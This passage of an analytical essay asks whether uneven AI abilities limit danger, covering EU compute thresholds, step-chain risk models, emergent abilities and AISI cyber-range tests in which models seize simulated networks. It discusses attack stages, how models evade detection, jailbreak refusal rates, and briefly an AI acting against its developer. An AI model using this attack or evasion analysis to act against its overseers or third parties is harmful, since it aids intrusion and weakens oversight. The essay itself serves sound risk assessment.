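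A system's floor, taken literally as its lowest score, would also be a poor warning of danger. Suppose a system scores 60 on reasoning, programming and planning but 20 on counting objects in pictures. If the first three scores rise to 90, the system becomes much more useful to an attacker, but its floor stays at 20 while its average rises from 50 to 72.5. An average is therefore a more practical measure of general capability, though a large improvement in a single field can raise it too.

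### Training compute as a trigger for scrutiny

This view implies a policy of examining every model above some general level of capability, whatever its particular strengths. Regulators want to identify these models before anyone has tested them, so they use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. One Nvidia A100, a chip made for AI, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed, so 10²⁵ operations would take about 53,000 of them a week. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, estimated that renting the computing power for a training run of that size would cost about $7 million, not counting staff or earlier experiments.

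The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, uses general capability to decide which general-purpose models count as posing "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below the compute threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent.

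More compute tends to reduce a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts data such as the next word in a text. Lower loss tends to bring greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring greater risk, partly because people rely more on capable models, so failures can affect more people. Heim and Koessler concede that capable models may also fail less often, and that nobody has the data to say which effect is larger.

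They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because none of these correlations is perfect. Even if each one is strong, the overall correlation between compute and risk can be much weaker. If all three relationships were linear with a correlation of 0.8 and independent errors, the overall correlation would be 0.8³, or about 0.51.

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds anyway, because more accurate measures cost more or come too late. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, from the model's design and the amount of training data. Cloud companies can check the figure without seeing the developer's secrets. A developer might be able to lower a model's score on a particular test without making the model much weaker, but cutting the model's training compute usually makes it less capable. Large training runs are expensive, so thresholds mostly spare universities and small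 companies.

This is an argument for using compute as an easy first filter. Heim and Koessler want tests of the model itself to determine which safeguards it ultimately needs, so their proposal requires only that few dangerous models fall below the compute threshold, not that danger follow general capability exactly.

In a later study, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) suggest that a developer would typically know one to three weeks before the main training run begins that a model will cross the threshold. The Commission could therefore hear about a model before it was trained, but would learn little about its risks at that stage. Heim is an author of both papers, so the second does not independently support the first.

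Erben and colleagues also report that once developers refine a model after its main training run, compute correlates only weakly with average performance across many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on individual ones. This matters for the third view because a compute threshold could correctly identify generally capable models and still reveal little about which of them are good at hacking.

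### Whether to raise the EU threshold

As of 27 July 2026, the AI Act still set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The United States no longer has an equivalent because the government revoked a 2023 executive order that required developers to report on models above 10²⁶ operations.

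Many people think the EU figure is out of date. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision. Euronews (2025) reported that CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that a package of changes to EU digital law had missed the chance to raise the figure. The Commission can change the figure without a new law, but it had not committed to doing so by April 2026, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

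The number of models above the threshold is growing quickly. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one officially reported by its developer and estimated there might be a handful more. The research group Epoch AI later counted 33. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues recommend a threshold of 10²⁶, reviewed twice a year, so that regulators can focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

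Raising the compute threshold fits awkwardly with the idea that danger follows capability. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a threshold meant to track a fixed level of capability would have to fall. A threshold that rises with the largest training runs picks out the current leading models, and it may exclude models more capable than the leaders of a few years earlier. Erben and colleagues suggest that this might be acceptable because society may have adapted to the older capabilities and because regulators can examine only a limited number of models.

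Developers can also add capability without more training. A model may do better if it reasons for longer, makes repeated attempts or uses tools. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability that would take 10²⁶ operations of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10²⁴ in one that uses more computation when it answers, which would put the second model below the EU threshold. The figures are illustrative, but the problem is real because neither the EU law nor the revoked American order counted computation after release. Ansari concludes that thresholds are still useful for a first screening but cannot be the only form of regulation.

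### Specialised models below the threshold

The main objection to the third view is that some specialised models may be dangerous without general competence or a very large training run. One proposed example is ESM3, an AI model that designs proteins. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) puts its training compute at about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU threshold. The researchers judge that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier. This is their assessment rather than an experimental result, and they cite other researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk.

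Lowering the threshold would not by itself bring ESM3 under the EU's strictest rules for AI models, because these apply only to general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines suggest that a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, but ESM3 generates proteins. The guidelines are not binding and the law does not define "significant generality", but Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the law does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. Developers have rarely added safeguards voluntarily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools, of which only 3% had any.

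The revoked American order set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and ESM3 would have crossed it. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether this approach made sense. Specialised biological tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to catch them could cover many developers. Data quality also matters much more for these tools, so compute is a worse guide to what they can do.

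Defenders of the third view can reply that a protein-design model still needs a competent user to decide what to design, judge the results and do the laboratory work. General competence is therefore still necessary, but a person supplies it. This is a good reply to the fear that a novice could do great harm with ESM3 alone. It is less reassuring about experts, who already have much of the competence that the tool lacks.

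General-purpose AI could also help people use specialised tools. Qureshi and colleagues suggest that a language model with its safeguards bypassed could give novices much of the knowledge they need to use a biological tool, though not a laboratory or materials. If so, specialised tools will become more dangerous as general-purpose models improve, much as the third view predicts. But a regulator that examined only the general-purpose model might miss a danger that comes from using the two together.

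### Where the three views disagree

The three views lead to different answers to these questions:

1. Does risk rise gradually as AI systems improve, or does it jump when the last missing skill arrives?
2. Do separate hacking skills add up to complete attacks?
3. Is biological knowledge dangerous without laboratory skill?
4. How well can human operators fill the gaps in a system's abilities?
5. Does an AI system have to be reliable to persuade people?
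6. Is it a safety margin that AI systems struggle to pursue goals for hours or days without human help?
7. Do developers find hazardous skills before they release a model?
8. Do general capability scores predict specific hazards?
9. What protects people when the hazard lies in a single field?

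## Does risk jump when the last missing skill arrives?

An AI system may be able to do nearly everything a harmful task requires and still fail at one step. Some people think such gaps keep systems with uneven abilities safe, so it matters how suddenly that protection would end if the system learned the missing step. In a simple model, the risk could jump suddenly at that point. However, the jump is much smaller if an attacker can try many times or take another route, and it has already happened if a person can do the missing step.

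### A chain of ten steps

The model treats a harmful task as a chain of n steps that must all succeed. If the steps are independent and step i succeeds with probability qᵢ, the probability that the whole chain succeeds is:

P = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Suppose a task has ten steps, and a system succeeds 95% of the time at nine of them but only 1% of the time at the tenth. P is then 0.95⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.6%. Improvements to different steps have very different effects:

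| Improvement | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.63% |
| One strong step rises from 95% to 99% | 0.66% |
| The weak step rises from 1% to 50% | 32% |
| The weak step rises from 1% to 90% | 57% |

Raising the weak step to 90% makes success 90 times as likely, while raising one strong step to 99% makes it only about 4% more likely, a change too small for any practical test to detect.

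This reasoning comes from economics. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) is named after the one component, among thousands, whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the theory, a firm's output depends on the quality of work at each task, multiplied together, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one. A better worker at one task is worth most to a firm whose other workers are already good. Likewise, progress in a single skill adds most to the danger from an AI system that already has the others.

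A low chance of success does not prove that any one skill is missing. A task with ten steps, each with a 60% chance of success, also has a 0.6% chance overall. Raising one step to 90% increases the overall chance to only 0.9%, but raising all ten increases it to 35%. Broad improvement can therefore produce a steep rise too, as people who think danger follows general capability would expect.

### Retries, other routes and human help

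The ninetyfold jump assumes that an attacker works alone, has one attempt and knows only one way to reach the goal. Changing these assumptions changes the result:

| Situation | Weak step at 1% | Weak step at 90% | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt | 0.6% | 57% | Ninetyfold |
| 100 independent attempts | 47% | Almost 100% | About twofold |
| 100 attempts at one target, when the weak step always works on some targets and never on others | 1% | 90% | Ninetyfold |
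| A second route with ten steps at 80% each | 11% | 61% | About fivefold |
| A person does the weak step at 90% | 57% | 57% | None |

With 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.0063)¹⁰⁰, or about 47%. Much of the danger is therefore present while the system still fails almost every time. An attacker who can tell that the weak step has failed, and can repeat only that step, needs less effort. A hundred tries at the weak step alone raise the whole chain's chance of success to about 40%. These figures assume that failures set the attacker back very little and do not alert anyone, so defenders can get more protection from a system's weaknesses by making failures harder to recover from or easier to detect.

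Repeated attempts also help less when they fail for the same reason. A 1% success rate could mean that the weak step works once in a hundred tries on any target, or that it always works on one target in a hundred and never on the rest. In the second case, repeated attempts at a single target barely help, but an attacker who tried 100 different targets would still have a 47% chance of at least one success. A criminal who will accept any victim is therefore in a much better position than a spy who wants one particular file.

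Risk rises more gradually when a system has alternative routes, because its best route may not depend on its worst skill. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, applies similar reasoning to technical progress. When a goal requires solving several problems, the unsolved ones hold up progress, but when any of several solutions would work, progress comes from many sources and is less likely to jump.

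Human help can remove the jump altogether. *On Jaggedness* (2026), a blog post, gives each task to whichever of the two is better at it, the person or the AI system. For a person's skill hᵢ and a system's skill aᵢ, the formula becomes:

P = max(h₁, a₁) × max(h₂, a₂) × … × max(hₙ, aₙ)

If a person can do the weak step 90% of the time, the person and the AI system together already have a 57% chance of success. When the system later reaches 90% on that step, the chance stays at 57%, but the person is no longer needed. That still matters, because someone who could not recruit a specialist can now do without one. The formula assumes that people can split the work cleanly, as they have in some real attacks. *On Jaggedness* points out that some jobs are too messy to divide this way, so a person may have to take over several tasks together, including some that the AI system does better.

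The chain model suits deliberate attacks better than accidents. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) describes the path from a model with weapons-related skills to an attack as linear, but notes that small failures in complex systems can interact to cause a disaster that none would cause alone. Such accidents may have no last missing skill to watch for.

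### How separate skills combine

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues observed a jump of this kind in a small image generator (*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, 2023). They trained it on pictures of circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small. None of the pictures showed a small blue triangle, so to draw one, the generator had to combine skills it had learned from other pictures. It learned to control shape and size fairly early but colour only late in training. Its ability to draw small blue triangles then appeared suddenly.

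The average of the three skills rose much more evenly, "deceptively suggesting smooth progress". Okawa and colleagues caution against applying their results directly to large models, but they offer a simple formula for how such jumps might arise. If a model has a probability p of learning each skill in each period of training, and never forgets one, the probability that it has learned all n skills after t periods is:

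P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

With p at 10%, the results for one skill and for ten are:

| Periods of training | Has learned one particular skill | Has learned all ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 65% | 1.4% |
| 20 | 88% | 27% |
| 30 | 96% | 65% |

The model has an even chance of having all ten skills after about 26 periods. If the task required 100 skills, the model would need about 48 periods to have the same chance, less than twice as long. A task that requires many skills is therefore not necessarily far out of reach, if the model learns them at the same time and none is unusually hard. One very hard skill would delay the whole task, however quickly the model learned the rest.

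### The dispute over sudden abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic across a wide range of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

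If they were right, developers would get little warning from tests of smaller models. One of their examples shows that a flat score can mislead. Even the largest GPT-3 model failed a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that its design or training method might be the cause. A later model, PaLM, passed after much more training, without the major design changes that GPT-3's developers had proposed.

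Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score answers. A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text. If each token is right with probability p, and an answer counts only when all L tokens are right, accuracy is roughly:

accuracy ≈ pᴸ

This is the chain model with tokens as steps. If p, the chance of getting each token right, rises from 50% to 90%, accuracy on a five-token answer jumps from 3% to 59%, while the average number of wrong tokens falls steadily from 2.5 to 0.5.

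Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the jump became a steady improvement. With more test questions, they found that even the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing measures.

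Rylan Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the finding might end worries about unpredictable abilities. His paper is more cautious and does not rule out genuine jumps. Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that all-or-nothing scoring can disguise gradual improvement. They considered this an incomplete explanation, partly because smoother measures had not let anyone predict when the jump would come.

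The two sides therefore disagree less than the word "mirage" suggests. For safety, the all-or-nothing result often matters more, because an attacker who gets nine of ten steps right may still fail to break in. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* adds that researchers may identify the right smooth measure only after they have seen the jump. Testers can use Schaeffer's argument for early warning only if they choose a suitable measure beforehand.

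### Evidence that some jumps are real

Later experiments found jumps that better scoring did not remove. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 language models and tested them on 12 sets of questions. On four of these, including school mathematics and professional exams, the models did no better than chance until their loss fell below about 2.2. For the two sets of exam questions, this threshold remained when Du and colleagues scored models by the probability they gave to the right answer.

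Performance then climbed gradually, so developers who test often during training could have some time to react. But Du and colleagues found the thresholds by testing models on both sides of them. A developer whose models have not yet crossed the threshold for a dangerous skill would not know where it is. All four thresholds were also at roughly the same loss, so several abilities might start to improve together.

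Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found more abrupt changes in small models. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. For most of training, a model gave the right token a probability near zero, and then that probability rose sharply between one saved version and the next. The researchers studied ten models of each size, which differed in their random starting values. These models learned the skill at different times, and some of the smaller ones never learned it. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

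Baherwani and colleagues also made the skill appear sooner by copying a few attention patterns from the later version into the earlier one. These patterns determine which previous tokens a model draws on. Copying them recovered most of the improvement, which suggests that they were what the earlier version lacked. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) likewise found that models with different random starting values fell into separate groups, even on a continuous measure.

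Tests on one model may therefore be a poor guide to another of the same size, and even frequent tests during training might give no warning. However, these were small models doing simple tasks, so the results show that sudden learning is possible, but not how common it is in leading systems. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review published in November 2026, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all.

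### How large a jump matters

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes that general capability will grow fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort. It reports that most sudden improvements on individual tasks were no larger than 50 percentage points. Leaps from chance to over 90% were very rare, and the two main examples each involved roughly ten times as much training compute. It also argues that a system that suddenly improves at one narrow skill will probably still have other weaknesses that prevent it from completing real tasks.

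This is good evidence against a sudden jump in everything at once, but it is less reassuring about a system that lacks only one skill. In the ten-step example, raising the success rate of the weak step from 1% to 50% makes overall success 50 times as likely, and no other weakness remains to limit the effect.

Risk can also jump without a new model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that someone outside a company could discover a better way to prompt a released model or equip it with tools. Users everywhere might then gain an ability that the company never tested. Developers need a wider safety margin when such improvements are harder to predict.

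### What pass-or-fail scores hide

A system with a 0.6% chance of completing a task will fail ten attempts in a row about 94% of the time. Testers who record only complete successes would probably give it the same score of zero as a system that could do none of the steps. Yet the first system needs only one more skill to succeed more than half the time, while the second may be years away from that. End-to-end results can change quickly, as they did on one cyber range where AI systems went from failing every attempt to succeeding in every attempt.

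Partial credit helps, but some versions of it can mislead. In the ten-step example, the average score across the steps rises only from 86% to 95% when the weak step reaches 90%, even though the whole task becomes 90 times as likely to succeed.

Testers could instead count how many steps a system completes before it fails. That score depends on where the weak step falls. The system completes about 1.9 steps on average if that step comes third, and about 7 if it comes last, though its chance of finishing is 0.6% either way. A system that fails at the third step may look weak because nobody has seen it try the other seven.

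It is better to test each step separately. When the system fails a step, testers give it the correct result and let it continue. They might find that it can do nine of ten steps, which is itself a warning. They can then ask how quickly it is improving at the remaining step and whether a person could already do that step.

Models may still score zero on the weak step for a long time. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure progress even then, by giving models part of a worked solution and varying how much is revealed. On a set of school mathematics problems, scores without hints stayed near zero until training compute reached about 10²² operations. With half the words of the solution visible, models trained with about a thousandth of that compute scored above 7%.

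Accuracy also rose smoothly as the hints became more complete, so van Adrichem and colleagues could fit a curve to the small models' scores at every hint level and use it to predict how a larger model would do without hints. Across several model families and three question sets, their median error was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for the standard method.

Developers might use the same approach to estimate when a model will acquire a dangerous skill, but they would need correct solutions to reveal as hints, and these may not exist for a new kind of attack. The experiments also covered mathematics and exam questions. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect, but have not shown, that hints will help predict success on long tasks that a system carries out by itself.

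## Do hacking skills add up to complete attacks?

In 2026, two OpenAI models repeatedly took control of a well-secured simulated company network without human help. Earlier AI systems could solve hard security puzzles but could not carry out a complete attack, which could be cited as a clear example of gaps in competence keeping uneven systems safe. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so it is still unclear how the two models would do against security staff who notice an intruder and respond.

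### The stages of an intrusion

Security specialists usually describe an intrusion as a chain of stages. A well-known version from the defence company Lockheed Martin has seven:

| Stage | What the attacker does |
| --- | --- |
| Reconnaissance | Learns about the target's people and systems |
| Weaponization | Prepares malicious software or other tools |
| Delivery | Gets the tools to the target, for example by email |
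| Exploitation | Takes advantage of a flaw or a person's mistake |
| Installation | Secures lasting access |
| Command and control | Directs the compromised computers from outside |
| Actions on objectives | Steals data, disrupts systems or pursues some other goal |

In a real attack, someone who gets into one computer on a company network often has to look around, find a way into the next and keep going until they reach something valuable. The stages of an attack also call for different skills. Delivery may depend on fooling an employee, while exploitation may require detailed knowledge of a particular program. Defenders can stop an attack by blocking any essential stage.

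### Why security puzzles were weak evidence

The most common tests of an AI system's hacking ability are capture-the-flag puzzles, the hidden-text puzzles that Goemans and colleagues proposed as proxy tasks. These puzzles are easy to score, but they leave out much of what makes an attack difficult. The player knows that a way in exists and often has only one program or computer to examine. Ghanem (2025) added in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that puzzles lack realism and complexity, and are a poor guide to how a system copes with defensive monitoring. AISI therefore began building its own cyber ranges, with a mix of operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive software.

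Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned similar criticisms into a method in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). They argued that a high puzzle score reveals little about how AI would change real attacks, because some stages of an attack, which they call bottlenecks, hold attackers back much more than others. Discovering a flaw that nobody else knows about can take an expert months, so an AI system that did it quickly could put sophisticated attacks within reach of many more people. Speeding up a stage that attackers already find easy would matter much less.

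Their method has four steps:

1. Collect representative attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues examined more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of other incidents, and chose seven common types of attack.
2. Find the bottlenecks in each type, using detailed records of past breaches and experts' estimates of what each stage cost the attackers.
3. Test AI systems on tasks that match those bottlenecks.
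4. Estimate how much cheaper the systems would make each attack.

For the third step, an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash attempted 50 unpublished puzzles. It solved 11: both of the simplest and 4 of the 8 easy ones, but only 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones.

Its results also varied by skill. The model succeeded on 40% of tasks that involved avoiding detection or hiding who was responsible, but on only about 6% that involved exploiting flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues thought it might have done better on the first kind because those tasks relied less on long sequences of exact commands. In multi-step tasks, the model made small errors that caused later steps to fail. It also fell back on generic strategies or kept trying slight variations of failed approaches. The researchers concluded that AI was mainly making attackers faster and letting them work at larger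 scale, and that this model could not give them breakthrough capabilities.

That was a reasonable judgment of Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the test was limited. The model could issue only 30 commands per puzzle and might have solved more puzzles with a higher limit. Although the framework covers attacks from start to finish, most of the test tasks measured only one skill or a few at a time. A system that passed every task might still have been unable to combine the skills in a complete attack.

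### The Last Ones

AISI built a simulated company network, called The Last Ones, to test directly whether hacking skills add up to a complete attack. The network is small and weakly defended, and its designers included a route that an attacker could follow. The attack takes 32 steps, from the first reconnaissance to a full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

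In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack. Anthropic announced the model that month and considered it too powerful for general release. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The seven failed attempts must therefore have averaged about 18 steps, more than half of the attack. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

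Mythos Preview also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles, none of which any model had solved before April 2025. That score would have been a very poor guide to its performance on the range. If each of the 32 steps had been as hard as an expert puzzle, and the model had only one try at each, it would have finished about once in 24,000 attempts (0.73³²). Most of the steps were probably easier, and the model could retry when something failed. Multiplying puzzle scores can therefore make a complete attack look much less likely than it is.

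Puzzle scores were still useful for comparing models. GPT-5.5, the second model to finish The Last Ones, scored 71.4% on AISI's expert puzzles, compared with 52.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.4, according to gentic.news. The models with the best component skills completed the attack first, though nobody could have predicted from their scores how often they would succeed.

The Decoder reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 in April. If all 32 steps were equally hard, raising the success rate at each step from 96.3% to 98.4% would be enough to double the completion rate. Some of the difference could also be luck, since each version made only ten attempts.

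Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the newer version also solved Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version had never finished it. That version got stuck in the ordinary office network before it could attempt much else, so its failure is not good evidence that it lacked knowledge of industrial systems.

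Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating the danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) records one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 was about as good on a range of cyber benchmarks. The similar scores are a good reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was unique, but they don't make either model less capable.

AISI cautioned that The Last Ones had no defensive software and no people responding to the attack, and that a model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but that nobody could yet say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

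### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing a much harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The network follows many standard defensive practices and runs software that automatically looks for malicious activity on individual computers.

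The most important difference between Zero Energy and The Last Ones is that AISI did not plant a way into Zero Energy. An attacker who knows that a weakness was planted can keep looking for it, and can often guess what kind it is. The models attacking Zero Energy had no such help, because its designers had tried to leave no weaknesses.

Each model received a goal, to gain administrative control of the company's research systems, and no further instructions. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models, and Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds the typical times and costs:

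| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, counting only the use of the model.

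GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in a row are strong evidence that it is reliable on this network. If its true success rate were below about 78%, its chance of succeeding all twelve times would have been less than one in 20. AISI tested the model from 10 to 13 November, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Seven months earlier, the best model in AISI's tests had failed most of its attempts on a far easier network.

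The models succeeded by forming hypotheses about how the network's defences worked, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. Rodriguez and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash, by contrast, tended to repeat generic strategies until it ran out of turns.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the model spent five hours breaking into the network, while people spent five months building it. Some news coverage treated these as the same task and suggested that the model had done in five hours what took people five months. A fair comparison would need human experts to attack the same network from the same starting position.

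### Limits of the Zero Energy test

AISI tested the models without the safeguards that apply to public use. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who keeps rewording a request may eventually get an answer, but a complete attack would need the model to cooperate for hours while OpenAI monitored the account. Someone who stole the model, or had approved access to a less restricted version, would face fewer obstacles.

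The test network had automated software that could block some actions, but no person or AI system investigated alerts, disconnected computers or changed passwords in response to the attack. The test therefore cannot show whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access for long or do real damage on a live network.

A setup mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than an outsider would have. They had no login details, but AISI considers their position similar to that of an attacker who already has a foothold in the network. The result is therefore good evidence that the models can move through a hardened network, but weaker evidence that they can get into one from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

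How much the foothold matters depends on the attacker. Rodriguez and colleagues describe phishing, or tricking someone into giving access, as one of the main ways into a network. A criminal who is already good at phishing could supply the foothold and leave the rest to the model. An AI system acting against its developer's wishes would have to get in by itself, unless it was already running on the target network.

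AISI had switched off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems had not received security updates from September 2026 onwards. The goal was also narrow, because an attacker who wants to steal valuable research has to find the right files and get them out, as well as take control of the computers that hold them.

The effect of the network's size on the test's difficulty is less clear. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. A larger network would have given the models more to search, but also more forgotten accounts, outdated software and careless employees to exploit. AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but cannot quantify the difference.

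GPT-5.6 Sol's failure offers little reassurance. Thesis9 reports AISI's remark that this older model might have succeeded with more time, more computation or different prompts. The contrast between no successes and 12 out of 12 may therefore exaggerate the difference in the models' underlying abilities. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes a separate test of complete attacks in which GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in some attempts. Its average success rate was 27%, compared with 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

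AISI wants people to read the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling". The models had no internet access, which a real attacker could use to look up information or download tools. They might also have performed better with better supporting software, a larger budget or a person guiding them. However, no one was watching the network, and the models might do worse than these results against an active security team.

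### OpenAI's first Critical rating

GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI says it rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. OODA Loop reported that OpenAI at first could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, and had concluded by the September release that the model had it.

Much of OpenAI's published evidence concerned component skills, particularly turning software flaws into working attacks. According to ThaiCERT, Thailand's cyber emergency team, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 12% of the time on the version of ExploitBench built from recent flaws, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded about three times as often and used roughly half as many tokens. ThaiCERT adds that GPT-6 Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws while building attacks. On ExploitGym, a harder test, GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4%, according to noze.it's *GPT-6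 Astra: has the AGI era really begun?*.

Each of Irregular's simplest tests isolates one task, such as exploiting a flaw or evading detection, and GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 at least once. The model averaged 59% on the test that requires it to plan a whole attack, adapt and recover from failures along the way. These figures are not directly comparable, because a test counted towards the 20 if the model solved it in any one of several attempts. Still, they are consistent with a model that has most of the component skills and can often, but not always, combine them.

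A third set of tests, FrontierCyber, uses real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. The small number of challenges at each level might explain some of this. But if the pattern is real, it weakens inability arguments that rely on easy tasks, because testing GPT-5.6 Sol only on the easy challenges would have revealed little about how it would do on the hard ones. Both models scored zero in the last row, so some targets were beyond them, at least with the effort that Irregular put in.

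The first of OpenAI's two ways for a model to reach Critical is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems. The public evidence on whether GPT-6 Astra can do this is incomplete. It clearly can in some systems, including web browsers, but it failed more than half of Irregular's hard challenges and all of the elite ones. Whether it can do so in "many" systems is a matter of judgment.

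The evidence is stronger for the other way to qualify, which is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal. AISI thinks its Zero Energy results support OpenAI's rating on this point for both Astra models. OpenAI's definition does not mention live defenders, so the test network can count as hardened even though it had no security team. A model needs to qualify in only one way, so the rating looks justified. AISI's conclusion is also useful because it comes from AISI's own test, whereas OpenAI was rating its own product.

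### How much of the old gap remains

On small networks, the best models can now plan an attack, keep track of it and recover when something goes wrong. The original objection to puzzles was that a system might have all the separate skills and still be unable to do this. GPT-6.2 Astra worked for a median of more than 15 hours on Zero Energy and reached its goal every time. The July intrusion at Hugging Face had already shown that OpenAI's models could carry out a multi-step attack on a real company.

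This is a serious problem for the view that uneven systems are safe because they lack general competence. GPT-6 Astra was still far from perfect at multi-step professional work, but it could complete a long and difficult attack. The ability to plan and recover from mistakes may be partly specific to each field, or a model may need less of it where it has a very strong specialist skill. Either way, a model's failure at ordinary work is poor evidence that it will fail at hacking.

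What remains is mostly the difference between an unwatched network and a defended one. On AISI's ranges, a model can try something, fail and try again for as long as its budget lasts. In a company with an alert security team, each failure might reveal the attack. Suppose an attack involves 200 suspicious actions and defenders have the same chance, d, of catching each one. The chance that the attacker finishes without being caught is:

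P = (1 − d)²⁰⁰

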